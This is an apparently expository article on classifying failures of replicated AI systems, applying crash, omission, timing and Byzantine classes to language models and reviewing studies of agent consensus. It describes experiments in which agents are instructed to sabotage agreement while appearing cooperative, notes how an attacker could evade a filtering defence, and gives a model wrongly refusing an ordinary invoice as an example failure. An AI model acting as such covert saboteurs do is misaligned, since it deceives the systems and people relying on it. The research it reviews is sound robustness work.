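# Classifying the failures of AI systems that run as redundant or replicated copies

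## What is a failure mode, and why does redundancy depend on it?

Redundancy in computing means running more components than a job needs, so that the service survives when one of them breaks. The components may be servers, processors, programs or, in an AI system, trained models. A failure mode is the way in which a component's service goes wrong. The component may stop answering, answer too late, or answer on time with something false. Engineers who add redundancy have to decide which of these to expect, because a spare that can take over when a component stops answering may not help when a component gives false answers.

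Suppose a company uses a language model to read invoices and report the total due. It runs three copies of the model on three servers and sends every invoice to all three. A small program called the voter then returns any total that at least two copies reported. If an invoice is for 1,240 euros and one server loses power, the other two copies still report 1,240 and the voter returns it. If one copy misreads the invoice and reports 1,420, the voter still returns 1,240 because the other two agree. The user notices nothing in either case, and engineers say that the group has masked the failure. But if two copies report 1,420, the voter returns that wrong total to the user. The equipment is the same in all three cases, so the result depends on how the copies failed and how many failed in the same way.

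### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary for describing failures comes largely from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that drew on more than two decades of committee work on terminology. The paper defines a failure as the event in which delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of a system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

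In the invoice system, the fault could be a damaged memory chip in one server. The chip corrupts some of the numbers stored in it, which is the error, and the copy then reports 1,420 euros, which is the failure. A fault can also stay dormant for years if the damaged cell never holds anything the calculation needs. Faults can also be non-physical. If the training data contained few invoices that print the tax below the total, the model may have learned a rule that misreads them. This fault is in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and stays dormant until such an invoice arrives. Replicas, which are running copies of one component, have the same weights and therefore the same fault.

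The chain from fault to failure repeats at each level of a system. When one copy wrongly reports 1,420, that copy has failed, but in the larger system its failure is a fault, and the wrong figure sent to the voter is an error. The system as a whole fails if the figure gets past the voter. The word "failure" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the copy or the whole service failed.

Avižienis and colleagues also define failure by what a system is for rather than by its written specification. An output can satisfy the specification and still be a failure if the specification left something out. They accept that failures defined this way can be "subjective and disputable". People can quickly settle a dispute over an invoice total, but a dispute over a summary or a piece of legal advice may take longer.

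*Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless et al., 2024), which sets out NASA's guidance for crewed spacecraft, uses much the same three terms. But it concentrates on physical causes such as wear and radiation, and mostly leaves out design defects. A bad rule learned in training is a design defect, so applying much of hardware practice to models requires care.

### Common arrangements

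A load balancer is a program that sends each incoming request to one of several replicas. If a replica stops responding, the balancer sends the work to another. But only one replica works on each invoice, so if it reports an incorrect total of 1,420 euros, there is no other answer to compare it with, and the error reaches the user.

In a primary-backup arrangement, one component does the work and the others stand by to take over. This takes little computing, but a backup must detect that the primary has failed before it can take over, and users wait in the meantime. In *Primary-Backup Protocols*, Budhiraja, Marzullo and colleagues (1992) proved lower bounds on the number of servers, the takeover time and the worst-case response time, with separate bounds for different assumptions about how servers fail.

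Majority voting, as in the invoice example, sends every request to every replica. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* gives the standard account. Schneider reasons that if the program is deterministic, working replicas that start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order will produce the same output, so any replica that differs from the majority must be faulty. Language models are often not deterministic, which is one of several reasons the older scheme fits learned components less well.

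According to Avižienis and colleagues, identical copies are adequate against physical faults, assuming that pieces of hardware fail independently. They also help against "elusive" design faults, which depend on a rare combination of internal state and request that a second run may not reproduce. They don't help against "solid" faults, because every copy contains the fault and the same input triggers it every time. Solid faults call for separately designed versions, an approach called design diversity. For example, two different models could read an invoice and a program could compare their totals.

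A related method needs only one model, which is sampled several times. A language model normally picks each next word at random from a probability distribution, so asking the same question five times may produce five different answers, and a program can keep the most frequent one. This is redundancy in time rather than in equipment. It removes errors that occur in a minority of samples. If the model gives the wrong answer, 1,420, in most samples, more sampling makes that answer look more certain.

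The last common arrangement pairs a complex component with a simple monitor. The model reads the invoice, and a few lines of ordinary code add up the line items and block any total that does not match. The monitor cannot do the model's job, but it can catch some of the model's mistakes. Popov and Strigini distinguish such asymmetric systems from symmetric ones, whose members all do the same work. They point out that engineers cannot simply assume that the members of a symmetric system fail independently. Engineers usually model asymmetric systems using coverage, which here means the fraction of the main component's failures that the monitor catches.

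### Cristian's classes and failure semantics

In 1991 the computer scientist Flaviu Cristian published a classification of server failures that teachers and designers still use. He sorted failures by what a client, meaning any person or program that uses the server, can observe. Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg (1994) tabulate part of the classification for students in *Instructor’s Guide for Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg Distributed Systems*.

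| Class | What the client observes | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No reply to any request until the server restarts | A server loses power |
| Omission | No reply to some requests | The network drops one answer |
| Timing | A correct reply outside the agreed interval, early or late | 1,240 euros arrives after the payment run has closed |
| Arbitrary | Anything at all, including a wrong value | A copy reports 1,420 euros |

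Each class contains the one above it. A crash is an omission that repeats, an omission amounts to a reply that is infinitely late, and the arbitrary class includes every failure. *Failure modes in distributed systems* (Videla, 2013) gives a longer chain, which adds a class at the narrowest end for crashes that other components can detect and another near the broadest end for arbitrary failures that message authentication would expose.

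Cristian noted an exception to this nesting. A server that crashes and restarts in its earlier state has only omitted some replies, but one that restarts without its memory (an "amnesia-crash") may then do things that no omission would produce, such as paying an invoice twice. Cristian called any incorrect response a response failure, and divided these into value failures, where the server returns a wrong result, and state transition failures, where it changes its records or resources incorrectly, as in the double payment. The distinction matters when a model does more than answer questions. For example, a model with access to a payment system can return "done" after paying the wrong supplier.

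The classes matter because a client must handle the failures that a component's specification tells it to expect, which Cristian called the component's failure semantics. Suppose the payments program sends an invoice to the model and gets no reply. The program knows the longest time that a message can take to travel and the longest time that the model can take to answer. If the model and the network suffer only omissions, then once the time for a round trip has passed, no reply will come and the program can ask again. If late replies are possible, the answer to the old request may arrive after the program has sent a new one, so the program must number its requests and discard stale answers. If wrong answers are possible, neither waiting nor numbering helps, and the program needs some way to check the total itself. A remedy for one class can also cause a failure in another. Coulouris and colleagues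 give the example of repeating a request. This masks an omission, but if the request is "pay this invoice" and the first one got through, the supplier receives the money twice.

Cristian called failure semantics strong when they allow few kinds of failure and weak when they allow many. The classic way to strengthen them is to add a second processor, run both on the same instructions, compare their results after each step, and halt both when the results differ. If one processor then produces a wrong value, clients see a crash, which is far easier for them to handle. The method works only if the two processors do not go wrong in the same way.

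Gärtner's *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* therefore makes it a first prerequisite that designers say which class of faults a system should tolerate before they add any protection. NASA engineers record this choice as a "failure hypothesis", which lists the number and types of component failures the design is to withstand, along with its assumptions about detection and recovery. Hodson and colleagues complain that designers often choose a hypothesis that makes the design look better than it is. Such designers analyse what happens when a unit stops working but not what happens when it acts at the wrong moment, although the second kind of failure is more dangerous and engineers have seen it in practice.

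### Four viewpoints on a failure

Cristian's ladder ranks failures by how much trouble they give a client. Avižienis and colleagues describe them more fully, from four viewpoints at once.

The domain of a failure is content (the information is wrong), timing (it comes too early or too late), or both. When both are wrong, the service has either halted or become erratic. A halted service shows a constant output, like a frozen display. Silence, meaning no output at all, is a special case of halting. An erratic service keeps sending output, but the output is meaningless.

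Detectability depends on whether the user receives a warning. A failure is signalled if a checking mechanism detects it and warns the user, and unsignalled otherwise. The checking mechanism can itself go wrong by missing a real failure or by raising a false alarm. For example, the monitor that adds up line items would raise a false alarm on an invoice with a legitimate discount at the bottom.

Consistency applies when a service has two or more users. If the payments office and the auditors both receive the same wrong figure, 1,420 euros, the failure is consistent. If the auditors receive 1,240 and the payments office 1,420, it is inconsistent, and Avižienis and colleagues reserve the word Byzantine for this case. Schneider uses the word for arbitrary and even malicious behaviour, including collusion among faulty components. His usage includes the narrower one, since a component that can do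 anything can also give different users different values.

The severity of a failure depends on its consequences. It ranges from minor failures, whose harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic failures, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater. Cristian's classes don't measure severity, and a failure that is easier to handle can be more severe. A crash is the easiest failure for a client to handle, but it may kill people if the crashed component was flying an aircraft. A wrong invoice total may require only a phone call to apologize, even though it belongs to the hardest class.

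Several terms in reliability engineering follow from these viewpoints. A system is fail-stop (or fail-halt) if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting. It is fail-silent if it halts by going silent. It is fail-safe if, to an acceptable extent, all its failures are minor. A fail-silent system therefore need not be fail-safe, as the aircraft shows, and a fail-safe system may give wrong answers as long as they do little damage. Schneider defines fail-stop more strictly, requiring the component to enter a state that lets other components detect the failure before it stops. A backup that has to know when to take over depends on this condition.

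### How many components for k failures

A group is k-fault-tolerant if it still meets its specification when up to k of its members fail. The number of members it needs depends on the class of failure.

If failed members only stop answering, k+1 members are enough to tolerate k failures, because at least one will still answer. The client can use whichever answer arrives first, since every answer that arrives is correct. For k=1, that means running two copies of the invoice model. If one server loses power, the other still reports 1,240 euros.

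If failed members can return wrong values, a group needs 2k+1 members and a voter that everyone trusts to tolerate k failures. Two copies are not enough for k=1, because if one reports 1,240 and the other 1,420, the voter can detect an error but can't tell which figure is right. A third copy breaks the tie. In general, k+1 right answers outvote k wrong ones, even in the worst case, where all the wrong answers are the same. If the wrong answers all differed, a smaller group could be enough. With three failures, for example, five members would be enough instead of seven, because the two right answers would be the largest group in agreement. But nobody can rely on this without knowing how the wrong answers arise. The rule also depends on the voter, which is not one of the 2k+1 members. If the voter fails, the group fails. Every working member must also receive the same requests in the same order,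 which Kangasharju's *Distributed Systems* lists as a precondition for both this rule and the k+1 rule.

Sometimes there is no trusted voter, so the members have to agree on an answer by exchanging messages. If a faulty member can send different messages to different recipients, and messages are unsigned, the group needs 3k+1 members to tolerate k faulty ones. Three members are therefore too few to tolerate even one.

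Suppose copy A reads an invoice and sends the total to copies B and C. All working copies must end up with the same figure, and if A is working, it must be A's figure. To guard against a faulty A, B and C tell each other what they received. B has received 1,240 from A and a message from C saying that A sent 1,420. B can't tell whether A sent two different totals or C misreported, because its messages would be the same either way. Since A may be working, B has to accept 1,240. But if A is actually faulty, C has received 1,420 from A and a report of 1,240 from B. C then has to accept 1,420 for the same reason, so two working copies end up with different totals.

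A fourth copy, D, removes the ambiguity. If A is faulty and sends 1,240 to B and C but 1,420 to D, then after B, C and D pass on what they received, each holds two figures of 1,240 and one of 1,420, and each takes the majority. If A sends three different totals, there is no majority, and all three use an agreed default. If D is the faulty copy instead, B receives 1,240 from both A and C, so D cannot change the majority. Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, who worked on a NASA-sponsored project on fault-tolerant computers at SRI International in the late 1970s, proved that tolerating k faulty copies takes at least 3k+1 copies, however they exchange messages, and that 3k+1 are always enough if messages arrive within a known time.

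Signatures reduce the number of servers needed. If C cannot forge a message from A, then a second, different total signed by A proves that A is at fault. Coulouris and colleagues say that 2k+1 servers are enough when recipients can authenticate the sender. With or without signatures, the protocol ensures only that the copies agree, not that their total is correct. If A misreads the invoice and sends 1,420 to everyone, all the copies will agree on 1,420.

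The number of units a designer needs depends on how improbable a failure must be before it is safe to ignore. In a storage example from Cristian, a memory unit fails to return a stored value once in 10⁹ reads and returns a wrong value without warning once in 10¹⁹. If a second unit steps in when the first returns nothing, neither returns a value about once in 10¹⁸ reads, but wrong values still get through once in 10¹⁹. Two units are enough if the customer can accept one wrong value in 10¹⁸ reads, and the designer may then treat them as if they never returned wrong values. If the customer will tolerate only one in 10²⁰, the designer has to add a third unit and take a vote, which lets wrong values through about once in 10⁴⁸ reads. That figure is the chance that two units go wrong on the same read multiplied by the chance, one in 10¹⁰, that they produce the same wrong value. Both steps assume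 that the units fail independently, and components that share a cause of failure can fail together far more often than this calculation predicts.

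## Do the classes from fault-tolerant computing fit learned models?

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a language model or an image classifier. Some machine-learning researchers sort the failures of these components by cause. *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) traces them to a lack of reliability or a lack of robustness. Knowing the cause helps a developer repair a model. But a program that receives the model's output cannot see the cause, so it needs classes like Cristian's, which describe failures as a client observes them.

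### The classes applied to two models

The table applies the classes to the language model that reads invoices and to a detector, a model that reports the people and vehicles in each image from a car's camera. In the table, "Byzantine" has the narrower meaning that different users receive different output.

| Class | Language model reading invoices | Detector in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The server runs out of memory and answers nothing until it restarts | The program stops and sends no more reports |
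| Omission | An overloaded service drops one request | The program skips one image |
| Timing | The right total arrives after the payment run has closed | A correct report arrives 0.3 seconds late |
| Content | The model reports 1,420 euros instead of 1,240 | The detector reports a pedestrian as a lamp post |
| Byzantine | The auditors and the payments office ask separately and receive different totals | The braking program and the route planner ask about the same image, and only one receives a report of the pedestrian |

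A crashed detector may keep sending the last list of objects it computed instead of going silent. Avižienis and colleagues call a system that fails only by getting stuck in this way fail-passive, as opposed to fail-silent. A braking program that treats silence as the sign of a crash would keep reading messages about road the car has already left. If each message includes the time the camera took the image, the program can detect that the messages are stale.

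If a detector examines an image and leaves the pedestrian out of its report, the report arrives on time with the wrong content. Engineers call this a missed detection, but it is not an omission in Cristian's sense. The class depends on how the designers define the service. If the detector is designed to send a message only when it finds a pedestrian, the same mistake produces no message, which is an omission. This omission is harder to handle than a lost reply, because the braking program was not waiting for a message at that moment and cannot detect that one is missing.

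Identifying a timing failure requires knowing when the answer was due. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, explains that a client can conclude from silence that a component has failed only if it knows the longest time a message can take and the longest time the component can take to react. It can then give up after two of these message times plus one reaction time. A language model's reaction time grows with the length of its answer, because it produces the answer piece by piece, and a model that works through a problem in writing first may need far longer for one invoice than for the next. Engineers can impose a limit by capping the length, but then some answers that would have been late are cut off instead. For the detector, a late answer does the same harm as a wrong position, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds.

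In conventional hardware, inconsistent output usually points to something unusual, such as a damaged connection or an attacker. A language model can produce it in normal operation, because random sampling may give two users different answers to the same question.

### Refusals, truncated answers and malformed output

Language models also fail in ways that have no class of their own in the older schemes. Suppose the payments program requests the total in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and receives text that its parser cannot read. This is a content failure, but the program can detect it at once. Powell divides wrong values into "non-code" values, which fall outside the set of valid messages and so signal the failure, and arbitrary values, which do not. Malformed output is a non-code value, so the program can discard it and request the total again. The failure then reaches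 the rest of the system as an omission at worst. Repeating the request will not help if the fault is solid, for instance if one supplier's name contains a character that breaks the format every time.

A truncated answer is a content failure that may or may not carry a signal. Model services commonly report why the model stopped writing, so a program can tell that an answer hit the length limit. If the program ignores that report, the failure is unsignalled to its users. A list of line items that breaks off mid-word looks incomplete, but one that stops after the ninth of twelve items looks finished and adds up to a plausible total.

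Refusals are harder to classify because a refusal can be correct service. If the model's function includes declining certain requests, declining one of them is not a failure, and complying would be a content failure. If the model declines to read an ordinary invoice because it lists laboratory chemicals, the refusal is a failure. The reply arrives on time, so this is a content failure, but the reply also indicates that no total will follow, so the client can treat it as a signalled omission. It also resembles a false alarm from a monitor. A partial refusal can go unnoticed, as when a model summarizes a contract and leaves out a clause without mentioning the omission.

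Whether a refusal is classed as an answer or a missing reply can affect the result of a vote. Suppose two of three copies refuse and the third reports 1,420 euros. A voter that counts refusals as answers will return a refusal. If it treats them as missing replies and takes the most common answer among the rest, it will return 1,420 euros, even though only one copy gave that total. If it requires two matching totals, it will return nothing. Designers must choose a rule in advance, and the best choice depends on whether a missing total does more harm than a wrong one.

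### Wrong answers without a warning

The typical failure of a learned component is an unsignalled content failure, meaning a wrong answer that arrives on time, in the right format and with no warning. A language model produces a likely continuation of any text it receives, and an image classifier assigns a label to any image. Neither checks its result against the correct answer, so a wrong output has the same form as a right one.

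Content failures can be very common even when every server is running normally. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, gave 100 fairly hard mathematics problems to two older OpenAI models before letting them exchange answers. GPT-4o-mini got about 80% right and GPT-3.5-turbo about a quarter. Newer models would do much better on these problems, but few hardware components with error rates near these would be kept in service.

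A model can attach a confidence score to its answer, which would turn some of its failures into signalled ones. But the same weights produce the answer and the score, so one fault can make both wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, in which each agent (a language model that exchanges messages with others) scores its neighbours' answers. An agent that is wrong and overconfident may score correct answers low and discard them.

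Outside checks are more dependable when the output is a number. If a car's radar also measures the distance to an obstacle, a simple program can reject any camera estimate that differs from the radar's by more than two metres. The estimates that pass may still be wrong, but by at most two metres plus the radar's error. Engineers call a component fail-bounded if its results are, with high probability, either correct or within a known distance of the correct value. Errors in a summary or legal advice can't be measured as a distance from a correct value, so this class is of little use for most written output.

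### When people dispute the correct output

All of this assumes that someone can say which output is correct, but the specification for written output often leaves that open. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by treating gaps and misunderstandings in a specification as faults. They add that people may recognize a failure only afterward, for instance through its consequences. A lawyer may discover that a contract summary was inadequate only when a clause it left out becomes important.

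*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents. The system divides office work into small actions, has several language models carry out each one, and takes a vote. The paper's theory requires each action to have exactly one correct output. In one of the three test applications, routing customer-support tickets, about 12% of the votes were contested, which the paper attributes to "subjective routing decisions". If a customer complains about a late delivery and a wrong charge, for example, one model may reasonably send the ticket to shipping and another to billing. Patel and colleagues called in more agents, up to 13 in all, and report that this produced a consensus every time. For a ticket like this one, however, the consensus shows only which reading the models favour.

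Perception has similar cases. A person pushing a bicycle may count as a pedestrian or a cyclist, depending on the rules used to label the training images. Two detectors trained under different rules will disagree about that person even though neither is defective.

Disagreement between hardware replicas is evidence of a fault, but it stops being reliable evidence when two different outputs can both be acceptable. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting their method to questions with one well-defined answer. Such questions are easier to study, but many people use language models for work that has no single well-defined answer.

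### Crash faults or Byzantine faults?

Researchers who apply fault-tolerance theory to groups of language models disagree about which fault class a wrong answer belongs to. The choice matters because designers use it to calculate how many agents a system needs.

Patel and colleagues treat wrong answers as crash faults, arguing that a mistaken model is not an adversary and that mistaken models seldom make the same mistake. They conclude that tolerating k errors takes only 2k+1 agents, instead of the 3k+1 of Byzantine theory. That number is right if the voter is trustworthy, but their reasoning is wrong because a crashed agent casts no vote, whereas an agent with a wrong answer votes against the agents that are right.

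Suppose a group has n members, of which c stay silent and w return wrong values. The remaining n − c − w members are right, and they are certain to win the vote only if they outnumber the w wrong ones. The group therefore needs at least c + 2w + 1 members, so tolerating each silent member takes one extra member and tolerating each wrong one takes two. Two agents are enough to tolerate one crash but not one wrong answer, because a voter cannot settle a disagreement between two. With no silent members and k wrong ones, the formula gives the 2k + 1 rule, which does not depend on the agents' motives or on the variety of their mistakes.

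Patel and colleagues take their number from Paxos and Raft, two protocols for keeping copies of a record consistent. These protocols do need 2k+1 servers to survive k crashes, but for a different reason, and the two rules give the same number by coincidence. In Paxos and Raft, messages may take arbitrarily long, so a server cannot distinguish a crashed server from a slow one and has to proceed as soon as a majority has answered. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one server, which carries earlier decisions forward.

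The 2k+1 rule also requires a trustworthy voter, and it gives no protection against the voter's own mistakes. The voter in the system of Patel and colleagues contains two learned components. The first converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the voter groups answers whose lists are similar. This lets "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same answer, but 1,240 and 1,420 euros might also count as the same, since the two sentences differ in only two digits. The second component, a language model, then picks the best answer from the largest group.

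Lee and colleagues, by contrast, group honest mistakes with attacks. They call an agent Byzantine if it passes on unreliable information in at least one round, whether it makes a mistake while following the protocol or tries to mislead the others. This use of the word is legitimate because the class of arbitrary failures includes both. It also reflects what a neighbouring agent can know, since a wrong total looks the same whatever caused it.

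However, designers who adopt the 3k+1 rule along with the label may build in protection they do not need. That rule guards against members that send different messages to different recipients. An agent that miscalculates a total and broadcasts it sends the same wrong value to everyone. All working members then hold the same list of totals and each can take the majority, so 2k+1 members are enough even without a central voter.

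In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues use groups of seven agents, three of them Byzantine. The classical rule would require ten agents to tolerate three Byzantine ones. The experiments do not contradict this rule, because it covers a harder problem. In the classical problem, the working members must reach agreement whatever the faulty ones do, and they cannot judge whether a message is plausible. In these experiments, the agents can assess each answer themselves, and the attackers only replay answers from a weaker model and claim full confidence in them.

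The number of Byzantine agents also changes from question to question and can exceed three. The count of three includes one attacker and two weaker models, and treats the four stronger models as reliable. But the stronger models in the mathematics test were copies of GPT-4o-mini, which got about a fifth of the problems wrong at the first attempt. On those problems, a stronger model passed on unreliable information and so was also Byzantine by the definition.

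Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls the classical Byzantine guarantees "inapplicable" to networks of language-model agents. Chu argues that classical theory assumes deterministic and verifiable behaviour, while these agents produce random outputs through opaque reasoning and may go wrong gradually. Classical theory also assumes a fixed number of faulty agents, but that number can grow as an attack spreads.

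Schneider's argument that a replica must be faulty if it differs from the majority works only for deterministic programs, so it fails for models whose outputs are random. But Shostak and Pease proved that in a group of 3k+1 members, the working members can always agree if no more than k are faulty. Their proof places no restriction on how the faulty members behave, so it covers members that are random, opaque or slowly getting worse. The working members have to follow the protocol, but ordinary software can handle the sending and counting. The model only has to supply a total at the start, and the working members will still agree on one figure.

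Chu's point about the number of faulty agents is stronger. The proof assumes that no more than k agents are faulty. If a malicious instruction passes from one agent to the next, the number of faulty agents can exceed any k the designers chose, and the guarantee no longer holds. "Inapplicable" is still too broad, because the guarantee does hold when no more than k agents are faulty, and its value depends on how likely that is in the real system.

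### Powell's assumption coverage

In 1992 the fault-tolerance researcher David Powell gave the name "assumption coverage" to the probability that an assumption about how components fail holds in the real system. Freiling and Armknecht point out in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage* that Powell made this probability conditional on the component having failed. If 999 of every 1,000 failures of a processor are crashes, the assumption that it fails only by crashing has a coverage of 0.999, however rarely the processor fails.

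Powell's 2004 slides give the consequence as a formula. The probability that a real system behaves correctly is the probability that it does so when the assumptions hold, multiplied by the probability that they hold, plus a small term for cases where an assumption fails but the system behaves correctly by luck. A mathematical proof can raise the first factor to 1 but doesn't affect the second.

The more kinds of failure an assumption allows, the higher its coverage. Assuming that a component fails only by crashing may cover most failures, while assuming that it can fail arbitrarily covers all of them. But allowing for more kinds of failure requires more components, and a larger group has more failures. Powell therefore warns that higher coverage does not always make a system more dependable.

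His worked example uses units that run for an average of five years before failing, in a ten-hour mission. He plots the probability of losing the system against the coverage of the crash assumption. A simple approximation, derived here from his model rather than taken from his slides, gives the coverage at which two of the designs are equally likely to fail. Let L be the failure rate of one unit, t the length of the mission and p the coverage. Five years is 43,800 hours, so Lt, the chance that a given unit fails during the mission, is about 10/43,800, or 0.00023.

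A design with two units that relies on the crash assumption is lost if either unit fails in some other way or if both units crash. The probability of loss is about 2Lt(1−p) + (Lt)², where the first term is for a failure other than a crash and the second is for two crashes. The alternative, a design with four units that tolerates one arbitrary failure, is lost if any two units fail. Four units form six pairs, so the probability is about 6(Lt)².

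| Coverage p of the crash assumption | Loss of the two-unit design, per million missions | Loss of the four-unit design, per million missions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.31 |
| 0.999 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 0.9999 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The two designs are equally safe when 1−p is 2.5Lt, or about 0.0006. The cheaper crash design is safer only if p exceeds about 0.9994, which means that fewer than six failures in 10,000 are not crashes. Adding a third unit to the crash design lets it survive two crashes, but can make it worse overall because three units, rather than two, might produce a wrong value. By the same approximation, the third unit helps only if p exceeds about 0.9998.

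Hardware engineers can sometimes justify a coverage close to 1 by building checks into each unit. GUARDS, a computer architecture from the late 1990s for space, railway and nuclear propulsion systems, used two units where self-checking supported the assumption that units fail only by crashing. It used three where units could fail arbitrarily but authenticated their messages, and four where they could fail arbitrarily without authentication.

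A language model is far from the threshold. Suppose the invoice model fails to reply to one request in 1,000 and returns a wrong total for one in 100. Missing replies then make up about 9% of its failures, so p is about 0.09. A second copy that answers when the first does not would remove nearly all the missing replies, but about one total in 100 would still be wrong.

Designers can also make different assumptions about different parts of one system. In Delta-4, a system from around 1990 for factories and businesses, Powell and his colleagues allowed the host computers to fail arbitrarily but relied on self-checking network controllers to fail only by crashing. Designers could do the same with learned components by assuming nothing about the model's output and leaving the parsing, message handling and voting to small conventional programs.

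### How many components fail at once

Powell's model separates the assumption about how components fail from the assumption that at most k of them fail. The old classes fit learned models without change in the sense that "arbitrary failure" covers every output a model could produce, so a designer who assumes arbitrary failures cannot be wrong about the kind of failure. However, learned models put the assumption about the number of failures at risk.

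Both formulas in the worked example are valid only if units fail independently. For example, 6(Lt)² comes from multiplying the chance that one unit fails by the chance that another does, which requires independence. If just one failure in 1,000 caused a second unit to fail, the four-unit design would lose about 0.9 more missions per million, three times its original total.

Replicas of a model have much in common, so they can make the same errors. Suppose a voter compares the invoice totals read by three copies, each of which misreads one invoice in 100. If the copies erred independently, two or more would be wrong on only about three invoices in 10,000. If they all misread the same invoices, because the training data contained few with that layout, the voter would return a wrong total for one invoice in 100, as a single copy would. The designers were right to assume arbitrary failures in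 both cases, but their assumption that at most one copy is wrong holds for 99.97% of invoices in the first case and 99% in the second.

The effect of correlated errors is easy to underestimate. Patel and colleagues prove that their system's error rate is at most (1−ρ)E + ρe, where ρ is the correlation between agents' errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), E is the system's error rate with independent agents, and e is the error rate of one agent. They state that a group of 11 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still make no more than 3.4 errors in a million. Their formula contradicts this. At a correlation of 0.99, it gives a limit of almost 5%, hardly better than one agent. At 0.08, the value they report for models from different families, the limit is about 4,000 errors in a million. Even a group of 13 would need a correlation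 below about 0.00005 for the formula to guarantee no more than 3.4 errors in a million. The real system may do better than its guarantee, but the formula gives no reason to expect this. Patel and colleagues do accept that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share.

Designers therefore need an estimate of how often components fail together. Freiling and Armknecht, summarizing a discussion between safety and security researchers, observe that such quantities are often measurable in safety engineering. In security, an expert usually makes an assumption instead and has to keep checking it, because it can stop being true without notice. Both descriptions apply to learned components. Developers can measure how often two models err on the same test questions, but the result holds only for similar inputs, and an attacker who finds an invoice that misleads one copy can send it to all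 of them.

Kopetz (2004), another fault-tolerance researcher, recommends that designers also prepare a "never-give-up" strategy in case their assumptions about faults turn out to be wrong. In the invoice system, this could mean sending an invoice to a person whenever the copies disagree. But if all three copies report 1,420 euros, nobody looks at the invoice.

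## Can AI agents reach agreement when some of them are faulty?

Some groups of language-model agents have no trusted voter and must settle on one answer by sending messages to each other. Several research teams have tested whether agents can do this when some of them misbehave, and the results seem to conflict. In one experiment, groups often failed to agree on a number even when every agent was cooperating. In another, groups of seven agents reportedly gave mostly correct answers even when six of the agents were malicious.

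### Failing to agree and agreeing on a wrong value

Fault-tolerance theory sets three requirements for a group that must make a decision. The working members must eventually decide (termination), they must all decide the same thing (agreement), and the decision must be acceptable (validity). Termination is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens, while agreement and validity are safety properties, meaning that something bad never happens.

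Suppose three agents discuss an invoice for 1,240 euros. If they are still discussing it when the payment run closes, the group has lost liveness, and the payments program receives no total, which is an omission. If they agree on 1,420 euros, the total is wrong and nothing signals the error, which is an unsignalled content failure. If the discussion ends with two agents at 1,240 and one at 1,420, the total a user gets depends on which agent they ask.

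Designers can trade one kind of failure for another. Requiring a unanimous vote lets through fewer wrong totals than requiring a majority, but one agent that keeps disagreeing can then hold up every invoice.

### A number with no right answer

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave agents a task in which no answer is better than another. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round it sends the others a proposed number with a short written reason, reads their proposals, and votes to stop or continue. A run ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds only if every honest agent then holds the same number and at least one honest agent started with it.

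The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, open models that are small by 2026 standards, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. With no faulty agents, 41.6% of runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. The task is easy when all agents cooperate, since a conventional program could succeed every time by taking the lowest number from the first round. Some prompts warned that there might be malicious agents. With Qwen3-14B, the warning alone cut the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and roughly doubled the time to reach agreement.

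The researchers then put eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B together with one to four agents instructed to prevent agreement while seeming cooperative. These agents had to send the same message to everyone, which made the task easier than the classical problem behind the 3k+1 rule. Berdoz and colleagues plot the success rates without giving the figures, but they write that even one such agent "collapses consensus success". Most of the failed runs reached the 50-round limit without agreement. Invalid outcomes, in which the agents settled on a corrupted value or stopped while the honest agents held different numbers, stayed rare however many malicious agents took part.

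A single malicious agent could not have blocked the vote, because six of nine votes end the game and eight agents were honest. The honest agents must have failed to converge or failed to vote. Their instructions may have contributed, because they were told that all agents must propose the same number to win, which a single holdout can prevent, although they were also told when voting that malicious agents might never agree. The malicious agents were told that they would win if time ran out, so timeouts were one of their goals. An attacker that wanted the group to choose a particular number might cause a different mix of failures.

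In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and a varying number of attackers that pushed the group towards high or low numbers. They counted any shared number as a success, so their experiment tests agreement but not validity. By the 3k+1 rule, 15 honest agents should be able to agree despite up to seven attackers. With six attackers, the groups failed in all 30 runs, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. This is consistent with the theory, which shows only that a successful procedure exists, not that a language model will follow one.

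When Anand and Pappas supplied part of such a procedure, agreement rose to about 100%, even with more attackers than the classical bound allows. Their filter, a few lines of ordinary code, sorts the numbers an agent receives and removes as many from each end as there are attackers. With one attacker and the proposals 18, 19, 20, 22 and 49, for example, the agent sees only 19, 20 and 22. The classical bound describes the worst possible attacker, but these attackers proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker who stayed within the honest agents' range could evade it. The filter also raised agreement from 60% to 100% in a small test with no attackers, which suggests that the honest agents had trouble converging on their own.

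### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

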